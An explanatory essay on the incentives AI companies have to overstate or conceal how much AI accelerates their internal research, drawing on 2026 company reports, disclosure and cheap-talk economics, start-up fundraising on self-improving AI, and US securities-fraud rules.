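# Why AI companies may overstate or hide how much AI speeds up their research

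## What companies claim, who is listening and what they stand to gain

Frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general AI models, now use those models to do part of their own research. Most of what outsiders know about the resulting speed-up comes from the companies themselves, and in the autumn of 2026 three leading companies described it differently. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met its own goal of building an "automated research intern". In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration. Some weeks later, however, the head of its Google DeepMind laboratory told a newspaper that AI's help in building AI had been a major factor in recent gains (Faisal, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, 2026). In November, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it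 "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress (quoted in Cotra, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Some of the difference may be real, since the companies do not all work in the same way. But each company also had reasons to overstate or understate the speed-up, and almost nobody outside could check the measurements.

### How AI research gets done

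In *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, split the work of a frontier company into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing the idea, building code and datasets, running the training and tests, analysing the results, and communicating them. For example, a researcher might pick an idea, such as a cheaper way to teach a model mathematics, and write the code to try it. The trial needs time on expensive specialised chips that every other team also wants. When the run finishes, the researcher has to judge whether the gain is real and would hold up in a much larger model, and then persuade colleagues to include it in the next main training run.

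OpenAI describes its own process in much the same terms and adds that a failure at any step can hold up the whole loop. Suppose a project takes sixteen weeks, eight of them for writing code, and AI makes the coding eight times as fast. The coding then takes one week and everything else still takes eight, so the project takes nine weeks, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. If AI wrote the code instantly, the project would still take eight weeks, so faster coding alone can at most double the project's speed.

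Researchers use the weeks they save to try more ideas, and then they run short of chips. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. But the company points out that its computing power had also grown a great deal, so its AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) cannot account for the whole increase. High-level planning was still a minimal part of what those agents produced. As AI takes over the easier steps, the steps it cannot do take up more of the researchers' time and determine how fast the research goes.

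### Researcher uplift and research acceleration

People often confuse researcher uplift with research acceleration. *Researcher uplift* is the factor by which AI multiplies a researcher's output per hour worked. *Research acceleration* is the factor by which AI increases the overall pace at which a company's models improve, compared with the pace before AI contributed much. Uplift is usually much larger, because research needs chips as well as people, and AI does not provide more chips.

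Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, estimated how much this would speed up research. Kwa used a standard economic model in which a researcher's output depends on code and on everything else, each weighted by the share of time it took before AI. If code output rises by a factor M, coding used to take a share β of the time, and AI helps with nothing else, then uplift is U = M^β. With M at 8 and β at one half, U is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. (This exceeds the 1.8 of the sixteen-week project because researchers in this model can shift towards work that uses more code.) Kwa then converted uplift to acceleration with a rule of thumb from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which raises uplift to the power 0.55 and gives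 the remaining weight to computing power. The resulting acceleration is about 1.8, which generously assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be.

Cotra, also at METR, asked how much uplift it would take to double overall progress. Kwa's rule gives about 3.5, while Cotra's rough estimate is 10. The two are close on how labour turns into research findings. Cotra treats labour and experiments as equally important, so doubling the rate of findings takes four times the labour. Cotra's estimate is higher because it includes two other factors. First, models also improve through growth in the computing power used to train them. If that growth does not speed up, findings must come two to three times as fast to double overall progress, which takes four to nine times the labour. Second, faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the uplift has to keep rising to hold the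 new pace. Cotra calls the figure of 10 very uncertain, but if it is roughly right, one company could truthfully report tenfold uplift while another in the same position reported a doubling of progress.

A *capabilities index* measures the results of AI research. It combines many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, into a single score whose slope over time shows the pace of improvement. Several companies have based their own versions on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without that technique improved by 6 points a year. Anthropic keeps an internal version, and OpenAI included its own in its November follow-up, also called *Research acceleration* (2026).

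An index is harder to inflate by accident than a count of lines of code, but it has two weaknesses. First, it measures how fast models improve but not why. The jump to 14 points a year seems to have come from a new kind of model, and more chips could also produce a jump. Second, it relies heavily on tasks with checkable answers. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to verify, which includes a good part of research.

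### Why the pace matters

*Recursive self-improvement* means that AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes the hope that automated researchers might find ways to keep AI systems acting as humans intend, and the fear that capabilities might advance faster than that safety work and humans might lose control of the systems. OpenAI concedes that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

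The problem for governments is largely that AI could advance faster than they can legislate. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that some economic models predict automated research could compress many years of progress into months, with large consequences for national security. Observers disagree about whether research will be automated to that extent. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Newman, Khan and colleagues on a July 2025 expert workshop, describes some who expect full automation and others who see a mundane extension of existing software tools. They disagree partly about facts that only the companies have.

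AI companies hold the evidence on how much AI speeds up their research because so much of the speedup comes from *internal deployment*, the use of a model by a company's own staff and systems, whether or not the company ever releases it. A model can begin speeding up research on the day employees get access. Outsiders can test it only if the company lets them or after its release, by which time the company may already be using its successor.

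### The audiences

Investors and regulators read the same public statements, so a company cannot publicly tell them different things. The table lists the incentives each audience gives a company. Most are inferences from how that audience can help or harm the company.

| Audience | Reason to claim more | Reason to claim less, or nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | Faster research promises better products and a lasting lead | A claim that proves wrong can bring lawsuits; a frightening one suggests that regulation is coming |
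| Recruits | Researchers want the best tools and a place where the field is moving | Automation threatens junior jobs; some candidates object to self-improving AI |
| Customers | A model that can do AI research can probably handle their work too | Buyers may ask what better model the company is keeping for itself |
| Competitors | An apparently unbeatable lead may discourage them | Details help them catch up; a large claim may spur them on |
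| Regulators | Openness earns trust and lends weight to the rules a company favours | A large figure can trigger duties under the law or the company's own safety policy |
| Governments | A national asset attracts contracts and political support | A strategic technology attracts state control, or even a takeover |
| Its own staff | Success is good for morale and encourages use of the tools | Staff may fear for their jobs or demand a slowdown |

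Companies' own statements indicate that they consider competitors when deciding what to publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) records that Anthropic let METR study its internal data and then removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". OpenAI likewise promises to keep publishing its progress while "balancing the need to protect security and proprietary information". These reasons are plausible, but they may not be the only ones.

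A company can have reasons both to overstate and to understate how much AI speeds up its research when it talks to potential recruits. At a research conference in 2026, a reporter for The Information found young PhDs queuing at OpenAI's booth to meet its researchers and recruiters. Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, told the reporter that for most tasks he would choose the company's latest model over a human research intern. The remark makes OpenAI sound like an exciting place to work, but it also suggests that an internship there is unlikely.

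A company's incentives to overstate or hide a speed-up also depend on its competitive position. Google released Gemini 4 Argon after months of delays and a change of leadership at DeepMind, hoping to regain ground on OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). A company that is trying to catch up has a reason to tell investors and customers that its research is speeding up, but it also has a reason to play down a large speed-up in the safety report it has to file, where that would be unwelcome news. No document shows that either incentive shaped what Google wrote or what the head of its laboratory later said.

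### Four ways to mislead, and honest error

The crudest way for a company to overstate or hide the speedup is to report a figure it knows is wrong. This is also the riskiest way, because employees know the real figure and one leaked document can prove the reported one false.

A true but selective statement is safer than a false one. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in the private version, which METR read, the central estimate was just below double and Anthropic called it plausible that the true figure was higher. The public statement matched the company's best estimate but left out how close that estimate was to double.

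A company can also choose a convenient measure. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026) summarises research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI use increased the number of lines of code more than tenfold but the number of software releases far less. Both counts are accurate, so a company that wants to report a large effect can cite lines of code. METR (2026) notes that code output is difficult to translate into research productivity. The choice of measure can also make AI's effect look smaller. Google's finding concerned "end-to-end" acceleration, which may not reflect large gains in single steps, and Google listed the automation of some components as a separate finding.

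People outside the companies tend to overstate measures of AI's contribution to research when they repeat them. OpenAI reported that its agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. This measures running time, so an agent that spends eight hours on a failed task adds a full day to the figure. Kahn's article described it as "more than three days of research output". METR's conclusion about Anthropic covered progress on well-specified tasks, but Scripps News, in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), summarised it as saying that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year before.

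Omissions are the hardest to detect. Readers know that Anthropic cut evidence from the November assessment only because METR had secured the right to disclose that there were cuts. When no outside evaluator has seen the evidence, readers can't tell how much a company has left out.

A claim that suits the speaker may be an honest error, and honest error is common in this field. In a 2025 METR experiment, open-source developers did tasks with or without AI, assigned at random. They believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but Kwa notes that it had slowed them by about 20%. They had no shares to sell, so they lacked that motive to exaggerate. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that a staff survey offered little evidence about overall risk. METR cited the small sample, coarse questions, the survey's framing and the known difficulty of getting calibrated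 answers, all of which can distort results without anyone intending it.

Estimates can also be too low. In a follow-up to the developer experiment, METR (2026) found that many developers now refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who gained most from AI were probably staying away, so the results probably understated the speed-up.

The direction of a company's errors is a useful clue to bias. Innocent mistakes should overstate the speedup in some cases and understate it in others. If a company's mistakes keep favoring it, they aren't random, but the cause may be only a habit of checking unwelcome results more carefully than welcome ones. An outsider would need more evidence to prove intent, such as an internal draft containing an unfavorable figure that the company later removed.

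## When the word of an interested party can be believed

Outsiders can work out how much a company's statements and silences should change their minds, even if they cannot prove what the company intended. Economists have studied this problem since the early 1980s, mostly with salespeople and company managers as the speakers. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) sorts most of their models into two groups. In models of *verifiable disclosure*, speakers can withhold evidence but cannot fake it. In models of *cheap talk*, speakers can say anything without penalty, and nobody can check it. Experiment logs that an outside evaluator has inspected are close to verifiable disclosure, while a chief executive's remark in an interview is close to cheap talk.

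An example shows how these models work. Let v be a company's true research acceleration on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that AI adds nothing and 1 is the largest speed-up anyone thinks possible. Only the company knows v. Before outsiders hear anything, they consider every value equally likely, so their best guess is 0.5. The company wants them to guess as high as possible, for example because investors pay for its shares in proportion to their guess.

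### Why silence can give a company away

Suppose the company has solid evidence of v and can show it for free. A slow company then can't pass for an average one by keeping quiet. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains why, using the example of a seller whose boxes each hold 0 to 100 apples. The seller may leave a box unlabelled or label it with a minimum, such as "at least three apples", but may not lie. A buyer who sees no label should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with any apples would have said so. Likewise, "at least six" must mean exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written "at least seven".

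The AI company is in the same position. Suppose outsiders first assume that a silent company is average, with a v of 0.5. Every company above 0.5 then does better by showing its evidence. Only companies below 0.5 stay silent, so outsiders lower their guess to 0.25. Companies between 0.25 and 0.5 then gain by showing their evidence, and the guess falls to 0.125. After ten rounds it is below 0.001. Only a company with a v of exactly 0 gains nothing from disclosure, and outsiders who follow the argument to its end assume that every silent company has a v of 0. Economists call this process *unravelling*.

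Unravelling depends on claims that outsiders can check easily. A patient can look up how many malpractice suits a doctor has faced, but as Grossman notes, nobody can verify that someone is "the best ulcer doctor in the world", because "best" is too vague. "AI has transformed our research" is also too vague to verify.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result with a salesman who has several facts about a product and may conceal any of them. The buyer adopts what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism" and assumes that the salesman withholds only very unfavourable facts, so the salesman does best to reveal everything. This works only if the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something.

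Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time for only a few facts. The salesman shows the most favorable ones, so the buyer should assume that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. Similarly, if a company is known to track twenty measures of AI's contribution and publishes three, readers should assume that the other seventeen are no more favorable than the least favorable of the three.

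The reverse holds for a company that wants to look slow, perhaps because a high v would bring regulation. Outsiders should then treat its silence as a sign that v is 1.

### Two reasons companies stay silent

Companies do keep quiet, and not only the worst ones. Smith presents the two classic explanations in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford course notes.

Robert Verrecchia's model of 1983 adds a fixed cost of disclosure, c. It could be an auditor's fee, but for AI companies the larger part is probably *proprietary cost*, which is what a company loses when a disclosure helps its competitors. A company now shows its evidence only if v − c is more than outsiders' guess about a silent company. Suppose that every company below some threshold t stays silent. The average silent company then has a v of t/2, so t/2 is also the guess. A company exactly at the threshold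 is indifferent between speaking and silence:

t − c = t/2, and therefore t = 2c.

If disclosure costs a company c = 0.2, the threshold for disclosing is v = 0.4. A company with a v of 0.5 keeps 0.3 if it discloses, more than the 0.2 it would get by staying silent. A company with a v of 0.3 would keep only 0.1, so it stays silent. Once c reaches 0.5, no company discloses.

Outsiders who understand the model are still right on average. The silent 40% of companies have an average v of 0.2 and the other 60% have an average of 0.7, for an overall average of 0.5. But each company that disclosed has lost 0.2 by doing so. Smith points out that companies would be better off if they could commit in advance never to disclose, although society may benefit when the information they give away is useful to others.

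Companies stay silent more often when their evidence is poor. Richarson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, describes Verrecchia's later result that a company loses more by withholding information when the information is more precise, so the threshold for disclosure falls as precision rises. Suppose the company's evidence is so noisy that the best result would raise outsiders' guess only to 0.75 and the worst would lower it only to 0.25, with everything in between equally likely. If t now stands for the guess that the evidence would produce, the condition becomes t − 0.2 = (0.25 + t)/2. The threshold is 0.65, and 80% of companies stay silent instead of 40%. The available measures of research acceleration are noisy, so some silence would be normal even if every company were honest.

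The fixed cost is a simplification. Verrecchia, Kim and Taylor (2020), in *Voluntary Disclosure when Private Information and Proprietary Costs are Jointly Determined*, consider companies whose disclosure costs rise with how much they know that outsiders don't. That seems a better description of AI research, where a company that has found a way to automate its experiments has more to lose from disclosure than one with nothing worth copying. If disclosure cost every company more than half of its v, for example, all of them would stay silent, including the fastest, and outsiders could learn nothing about v from their silence.

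A company may also stay silent even when disclosure would not hurt its business. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asks why managers withhold information that would move the share price but would not affect future earnings. One answer, which Jung and Kwon developed in 1988, is that outsiders do not know whether the manager has any information to disclose.

Suppose half of all companies have never measured v and cannot prove that they haven't. These companies are silent and have an average v of 0.5. Some of the companies that did measure v are also silent, namely those below a threshold t, whose average is t/2. They make up t/2 of all companies. Outsiders cannot tell the two kinds apart, so their guess is the weighted average, and at the threshold it must equal t:

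(½ × ½ + t/2 × t/2) ÷ (½ + t/2) = t.

This simplifies to t² + 2t − 1 = 0, so the threshold t is √2 − 1, or about 0.41. Roughly 29% of the silent companies are hiding a poor result, which they can do because outsiders can't tell them apart from companies that have no measurements. If only one company in ten lacked measurements, the threshold would drop to 0.24.

The two models give almost the same threshold in these examples, but outsiders should put a silent company at 0.2 if disclosure costs explain its silence and at 0.41 if missing evidence does. It is becoming harder for frontier companies to claim that they lack evidence, since OpenAI's experiment counts and Anthropic's internal capabilities index show that both have measurements of some kind. Smith thinks that when managers clearly have the information, disclosure costs are the more likely reason for withholding it.

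### How far unravelling goes in practice

Alan Mathios, an economist, tested the theory by comparing sales of salad dressing before and after the United States made nutrition labels compulsory in the 1990s. Before the law, makers of low-fat dressings labelled them voluntarily, while many makers of fattier ones did not, as the theory predicts. But when the law forced the rest to add labels, the fattiest dressings lost market share. The labels would not have put shoppers off if they had already been assuming the worst about unlabelled bottles.

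Laboratory experiments support the same conclusion. In a game that Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin reported on in 2021, one player saw a secret number and could show or hide it, and another player had to guess it. The first player earned more when the guess was higher. Players in that role showed the high numbers and hid many of the low ones, which earned them more because the guessers were not suspicious enough of hidden numbers. Guessers did better when they got repeated feedback on their mistakes. The public gets little such feedback about AI companies, since it seldom learns what a company left out.

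Investors are more experienced than shoppers, yet managers still withhold a lot from them. Some studies that Smith cites found that firms often black out parts of the contracts they must file with the US securities regulator. Another found that managers on conference calls sometimes refuse to answer questions about amounts of money, places and dates, apparently to protect proprietary information.

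Managers also volunteer bad news more often than these models can explain. Smith suggests that some want a reputation for being forthcoming and others fear lawsuits. *No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016) argues that the risk of being sued for hiding bad news also makes companies less likely to announce good news. When hiding bad news is dangerous, silence suggests that there is none, so a company with good news has less need to pay to prove it. This effect matters more for a company with public shareholders than for a private one.

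### What talk can convey when nobody can check it

Much of what companies say about research acceleration comes without evidence that outsiders can inspect. If a company simply wants outsiders to guess as high as possible about its acceleration, its unsupported statements give them no information. Smith proves this in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 9*. Suppose two statements led outsiders to different guesses. Every company, fast or slow, would then choose the one that led to the higher guess, and outsiders would learn nothing from it. Their guess therefore stays at 0.5 whatever the company says.

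A company's claims can be informative if it wants to exaggerate only a little, perhaps because its next model would expose a wild claim. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses speakers of this kind. In the standard example, a company with a true value of v would like outsiders to believe v + b, where b is its bias. If outsiders took its figures literally, the company would add b to each of them. Outsiders would learn to subtract b, and the company would then add more. The company therefore cannot credibly report v exactly, but it can tell outsiders roughly which range v lies in.

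Take the simplest case, in which the company says either "low" or "high" and the dividing line is a cut at a. On hearing "low", outsiders guess the middle of the lower range, a/2. On hearing "high", they guess the middle of the upper range, (1 + a)/2. A company exactly at the cut must find the two equally good, so the belief it would like, a + b, has to lie halfway between them:

a + b = ½ × [a/2 + (1 + a)/2] = ¼ + a/2, and therefore a = ½ − 2b.

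If b is 0.1, the cut between "low" and "high" is at 0.3, and outsiders guess 0.15 when they hear "low" and 0.65 when they hear "high". A company at 0.2 would like them to believe 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it has no reason to lie and says "low". A company at 0.35 would like them to believe 0.45, which is closer to 0.65, so it says "high". When b reaches 0.25, the cut falls to 0 and every company says "high", so outsiders learn nothing from the word.

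With a smaller bias the company can be more precise. Each range has to be wider than the one below it by 4b, so three ranges fit only if b is less than one twelfth, or about 0.083. At a bias of 0.05 the cuts are at about 0.13 and 0.47. The lowest range is always the narrowest, so a company that admits to slow progress tells outsiders more than one that boasts. (Sobel and Crawford proved that reports of this form exist under much more general assumptions. Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in the proof and corrected them, but the theorem stands.)

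In this example a biased company loses precision, but it cannot push the average guess upwards. It has more influence when the listener faces a yes-or-no decision, which Smith also analyses. Suppose a regulator wants to impose extra safety rules whenever v is above 0.5, and a company wants the regulator to believe that v is 0.1 lower than it is. The company then admits to being "high" only when v is above 0.6. On hearing "low", the regulator estimates v at 0.3 and does not act, even though one company in ten has a v between 0.5 and 0.6 and should be covered by the rules. Even if the regulator knows this, following the company's answer may still be its best choice, because ignoring it would mean deciding without any information about that company's v. Thresholds in safety policies require this kind of yes-or-no decision.

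Listeners can sometimes learn more from several speakers by comparing their accounts. Smith describes a result by Marco Battaglini in which a threat to punish disagreement makes every speaker tell the truth, although Battaglini also showed that this arrangement is fragile. Listeners can't check statements from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic against one another in this way, because each company is describing its own research. An account of the same company's research from an outside evaluator or a former employee provides a better comparison.

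### Speaking to investors and rivals at once

Unlike the company in the example, real companies have several audiences, and a claim that impresses investors may also alert rivals. In 1983 Sudipto Bhattacharya and Jay Ritter modelled an innovating firm that could convince investors only by revealing technical knowledge that competitors could use. In the model, firms with more knowledge were willing to reveal more of it, so investors could infer how much a firm knew from how much it revealed.

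Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons showed in 1989 that a second audience can make cheap talk credible. A speaker whom neither audience would believe in private may be believed in public, because a lie that would help the speaker with one audience would hurt the speaker with the other. They also found cases where a speaker who would be credible to one audience in private is not credible when a second is listening.

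Frank Gigler's 1994 model, which Smith explains in detail, applies the idea to investors and competitors. A firm knows the demand, D, for a product that it and one rival both sell. Before production starts, it has to raise K dollars by selling shares. If it announces strong demand, investors value the shares more highly, so it can raise the money by selling a smaller stake. But the rival also hears the announcement and produces more. The firm's profit is ¼(D − m/3)², where m is the demand the rival expects, so profit falls as m rises.

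If the firm spoke to each audience privately, neither would learn anything, because the firm would always tell investors that demand was strong and the rival that demand was weak. In public it has to give both the same message, and it can credibly report a range. Firms with strong demand choose the more optimistic message because they care more about keeping their shares than about holding back the rival.

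An AI company can also make a believable claim without showing any evidence. Suppose that if it says "high" rather than "low", it gains 0.3 from investors and loses 0.5 × (1 − v) to the rivals it alerts, where v is the company's speed. The loss is smaller for a fast company because rivals find it harder to catch. The company says "high" only when 0.3 is more than 0.5 × (1 − v), so outsiders who hear "high" can infer that v is above 0.4.

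This credibility is easily lost. If investors offered 0.6, every company would say "high". If rivals hurt every company by the same amount, fast and slow companies would all make the same choice. Investors and rivals must give companies opposing incentives, and those incentives must differ between fast and slow companies. In Gigler's model, credible reports exist when K is in a middle range, because a firm that needs hardly any money has little reason to impress investors, and one that is desperate for money has little reason to worry about its rival. Frontier companies raise enormous sums, so their wish to impress investors may well outweigh their other concerns.

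The same claim may also serve a company with both investors and competitors. Smith notes that news of a firm's technical progress can lead competitors to cut back, in which case a boast both pleases investors and discourages rivals. If the news would encourage competitors instead, the company has a reason to withhold evidence, but an unsupported claim of success is also more believable, because the company makes it despite the harm from encouraging them. News of a large research acceleration could either discourage or encourage competitors.

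A company that briefs investors and officials in separate private meetings can tell each group whatever suits the company. Its published statements reach both groups, so they deserve more trust than its private ones, unless all its audiences reward the same claim.

### Where AI companies do not fit the models

The example treats research acceleration as a single number, but companies can choose among several measures that differ widely. *Unbalanced Information and the Interaction between Information Acquisition, Operating Activities, and Voluntary Disclosure* (Einhorn and Ziv, 2007) observes that accounting information emphasises some of a firm's activities and disregards others, because firms cannot measure all of them equally well. AI companies can easily count merged code, but they have no good measure of whether AI has improved researchers' judgement about what to try next. A company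 could therefore disclose everything it can measure and still leave outsiders with a poor idea of v.

The models also assume that outsiders know what the speaker wants them to believe. People often give extra weight to a *statement against interest*, one that harms the speaker if believed. But Google's finding of no significant acceleration was against its interest if the reader was an investor, and in its interest if the reader was a regulator. Suppose half of all companies want to look fast, half want to look slow, and outsiders cannot tell which is which. Suppose also that evidence is free and nobody can fake it. Companies that want to look fast hide any v below 0.5, and those that want to look slow hide any v above 0.5. Half of all companies therefore stay silent, and their average v is 0.5. Outsiders believed this at the start, so unravelling never begins. An outsider can draw conclusions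 from a company's silence only with some independent idea of whether the company worries more about its investors or its regulators.

Finally, most of these models assume the speaker knows v perfectly, or at least has some evidence about it. AI companies may have neither. The programmers in METR's 2025 experiment could not tell whether AI had sped up their own work, and a company has to add up the effects on thousands of people and a changing supply of chips. How much it knows also depends on how hard it looks. In *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (Pei 2015), the speaker decides what to find out, usually at some cost, before deciding what to say. A company that expects to keep an unwelcome figure to itself has little reason to pay for the study that would produce it. If the study is never done, an evaluator with access to every document in the company would find no sign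 that anyone had hidden anything.

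## Raising money and hiring on the promise of self-improving AI

Several start-ups raised hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026 on the promise of self-improving AI, before they had anything to sell. They have much the same reasons as frontier companies to claim a large speed-up, but fewer reasons to understate one, because they have few customers who might worry, little for rivals to copy, and almost no released products that a regulator could restrict. Their fundraising is therefore good evidence of how much investors will pay for the promise alone.

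### What three start-ups had shown

| Start-up | Founders | Money raised | Valuation | Public evidence at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive Superintelligence | Richard Socher, Yuandong Tian and six others | $650 million (May 2026) | $4.65 billion | No results and no product |
| Mirendil | Behnam Neyshabur and Harsh Mehta | $200 million (June 2026) | $1 billion | No product |
| Discovery Loop | Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals | $1.2 billion (closed December 2026) | Not disclosed | A count of automated experiments and an unexplained productivity figure |

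Recursive was four months old and had fewer than 30 employees when it announced its funding, according to The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million to build AI* (2026). It did not disclose which machine-learning methods it would use, according to SiliconANGLE's *Recursive Superintelligence raises $650M to build self-improving AI models* (2026). A month later, the company published its first results in *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026). Its system proposes an idea, writes the code, runs the experiment and uses the result to choose the next one. The system set records on three benchmarks. One is a contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible, where it cut the best time by less than 3%, from 79.7 seconds to 77.5. On another, which allows five minutes of training on a single chip, its solution reached a reference level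 of quality about 1.3 times as fast as the best public solution.

These results are fairly good evidence about the tasks they cover. Recursive published material from the runs for others to inspect, and it removed small cheats from the rival solution before the comparison. But it chose benchmarks with clear scores and quick feedback, which suit automated research unusually well. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs of AI models on a closely related contest, and the company says it is not strongly convinced that such methods would carry over to real model training.

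By late July the claims had grown. In Amazon's *Recursive Signs $410 Million Multi-Year Collaboration with AWS to Scale Self-Improving AI* (2026), Socher said the system could "outperform years of human optimization" and that "that advantage will compound". The first claim is narrowly true, because people had been working on the speed contest for two years and the system beat their record by 2.2 seconds. The second is a forecast that the June results did not test. They measured how well the system improved small test models, not whether it was becoming a better researcher, as compounding would require. Tian gave a more modest account in the Chinese press. A summary of the interview in Huxiu's *田渊栋加盟RSI实验室* (2026) put the technology at level 1 or 2 on a scale of 10.

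Discovery Loop has published less that outsiders can check. In *Our Seed Round*, Dean (2026) wrote that the company had run more than 5,000 "automated improvement loops" and that, on "various metrics", it was "at least 10x as productive per person as what we have seen elsewhere". The post doesn't name the metrics or the companies in the comparison, or give the number of loops that improved anything. A team of 43 experienced people with new software and plenty of chips might produce far more per person than a large company even without AI. If the figure describes researcher uplift, a tenfold uplift would mean a research acceleration of only about 3.5 under the rule of thumb Kwa used.

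The figure also came too late to explain most of the money. Wilson Sonsini (2026), the law firm that advised Discovery Loop, reported on the day of the August launch that Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures were already leading the round. Dean says the company built its experiment infrastructure in the days after the launch. The lead investors were probably betting on the founders, who had spent decades at Google. Another start-up, Ricursive Intelligence, raised $300 million at a $4 billion valuation less than two months after its launch, according to Latham & Watkins (2026). Its founders had already created AlphaChip, an AI tool that helped design three generations of Google's chips, and TechCrunch's *How Ricursive Intelligence raised $335M at a $4B valuation in 4 months* attributes the valuation to that record. So nobody can say how much of these valuations comes from the promise of self-improvement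 and how much from the founders.

### How a promise becomes money

The financial case for self-improving AI is that a leading company's advantage would grow even if its competitors did equally good work. Suppose two companies follow the same path, one a year behind the other, and the first year of research improves a company's model by 10 points. If AI adds nothing to research, each later year also brings 10 points and the leader stays 10 points ahead. If instead each year's model makes the next year's research 1.5 times as productive, the yearly gains are 10, 15, 22.5 and about 34 points, and after four years the leader is about 34 points ahead.

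The multiplier could also be below one, because discoveries get harder to find. If each year brought 0.8 times the gain of the year before, the lead would shrink to about 5 points after four years. The Next Web calls it an open question whether self-improvement will keep accelerating or meet diminishing returns. A start-up that reports a large speed-up encourages investors to believe that the multiplier is above one, but a speed-up alone cannot establish that, because AI might double the pace of research once and then not increase it further.

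An investor who believes in a compounding lead will accept heavy losses now, since each month of delay would leave the company further behind later. The same belief justifies buying chips early. Recursive has committed to a multi-year deal with Amazon's cloud division, AWS, worth $410 million, or 63% of what Recursive raised in May. In the announcement, an AWS vice president said that self-improving AI creates "a compounding demand for compute", which would benefit AWS because it sells computing.

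Founders also gain directly from a higher valuation. If Recursive's $4.65 billion valuation includes the new money, as such figures usually do, its new investors got about 14% of the company for $650 million. At half the valuation, the founders would have given up about 28% for the same sum. Gigler's model of a firm selling shares is based on the same incentive.

*Mirendil raises $200M to build AI that improves AI* (Dina, 2026) describes the company's plan to sell outsiders the kind of automated research that the big laboratories keep for themselves. Mirendil's founders had left Anthropic only six months before. Their pitch is more persuasive if people believe that AI is already speeding up research inside Anthropic and OpenAI, so a claim by one company can help others raise money. Frontier companies depend less than Mirendil on the promise of self-improving AI, because they already sell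 models. But they also spend far more on chips, and the prospect of a compounding lead is one of the best justifications they can offer for that spending.

### Recruits and prestige

Dean says Discovery Loop received thousands of job applications within 24 hours of its launch and held more than 400 in-person interviews. The post that announced the tenfold figure also invited readers to apply, so it was plainly aimed partly at recruits. But those thousands of applications came four months before the post. The applicants may have wanted to work with Dean, or on science, or at a company that had just found rich backers.

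According to Huxiu, Recursive had about 25 people in June and wanted 40, so hiring a handful of well-known researchers could change what it was able to do. Tian compared engineers who move between big technology companies to fish jumping between pools that are drying up, saying that AI can already do most of the work of mid-level staff. Tian may sincerely believe this, but it also gives those engineers a reason to join a company like Recursive.

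Discovery Loop's investors include more than 200 individuals, among them the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, and three of its staff hold the ACM Prize in Computing. Famous backers and staff make it easier to attract more investors and recruits. It is hard to tell whether claims of acceleration add much to this, since the evidence is mostly the companies' own announcements, and nobody has compared how well similar start-ups recruit with and without such claims. For frontier companies, the pressure is probably to keep the people they have. If a laboratory's researchers can leave and raise $200 million within months, it has good reason to persuade them that the fastest progress is happening at the laboratory.

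### Where exaggeration becomes illegal

The main American rule against misleading investors is Rule 10b-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which covers private start-ups as well as listed companies. It prohibits untrue statements of material fact in connection with the purchase or sale of securities. It also prohibits leaving out a material fact if the omission makes the rest misleading. A fact is *material* if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The Supreme Court held in Basic v. Levinson (1988) that courts should judge whether a possible future event is material by weighing its probability against its size. By that test, even a small chance of runaway self-improvement could be material. Whoever brings the case must also show that the speaker meant to deceive or, in most courts, was reckless about the truth.

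The rule lets companies express a lot of optimism. Courts assume no reasonable investor would rely on vague praise, which lawyers call *puffery*, so a company can safely claim "amazing strides". A 1995 law also shields listed companies from private lawsuits over forecasts if the forecasts come with meaningful warnings or the plaintiff cannot prove the speaker knew they were false. This protection does not cover private start-ups or a company's first public share offering, such as Anthropic's, but courts often protect forecasts with specific warnings in those cases too.

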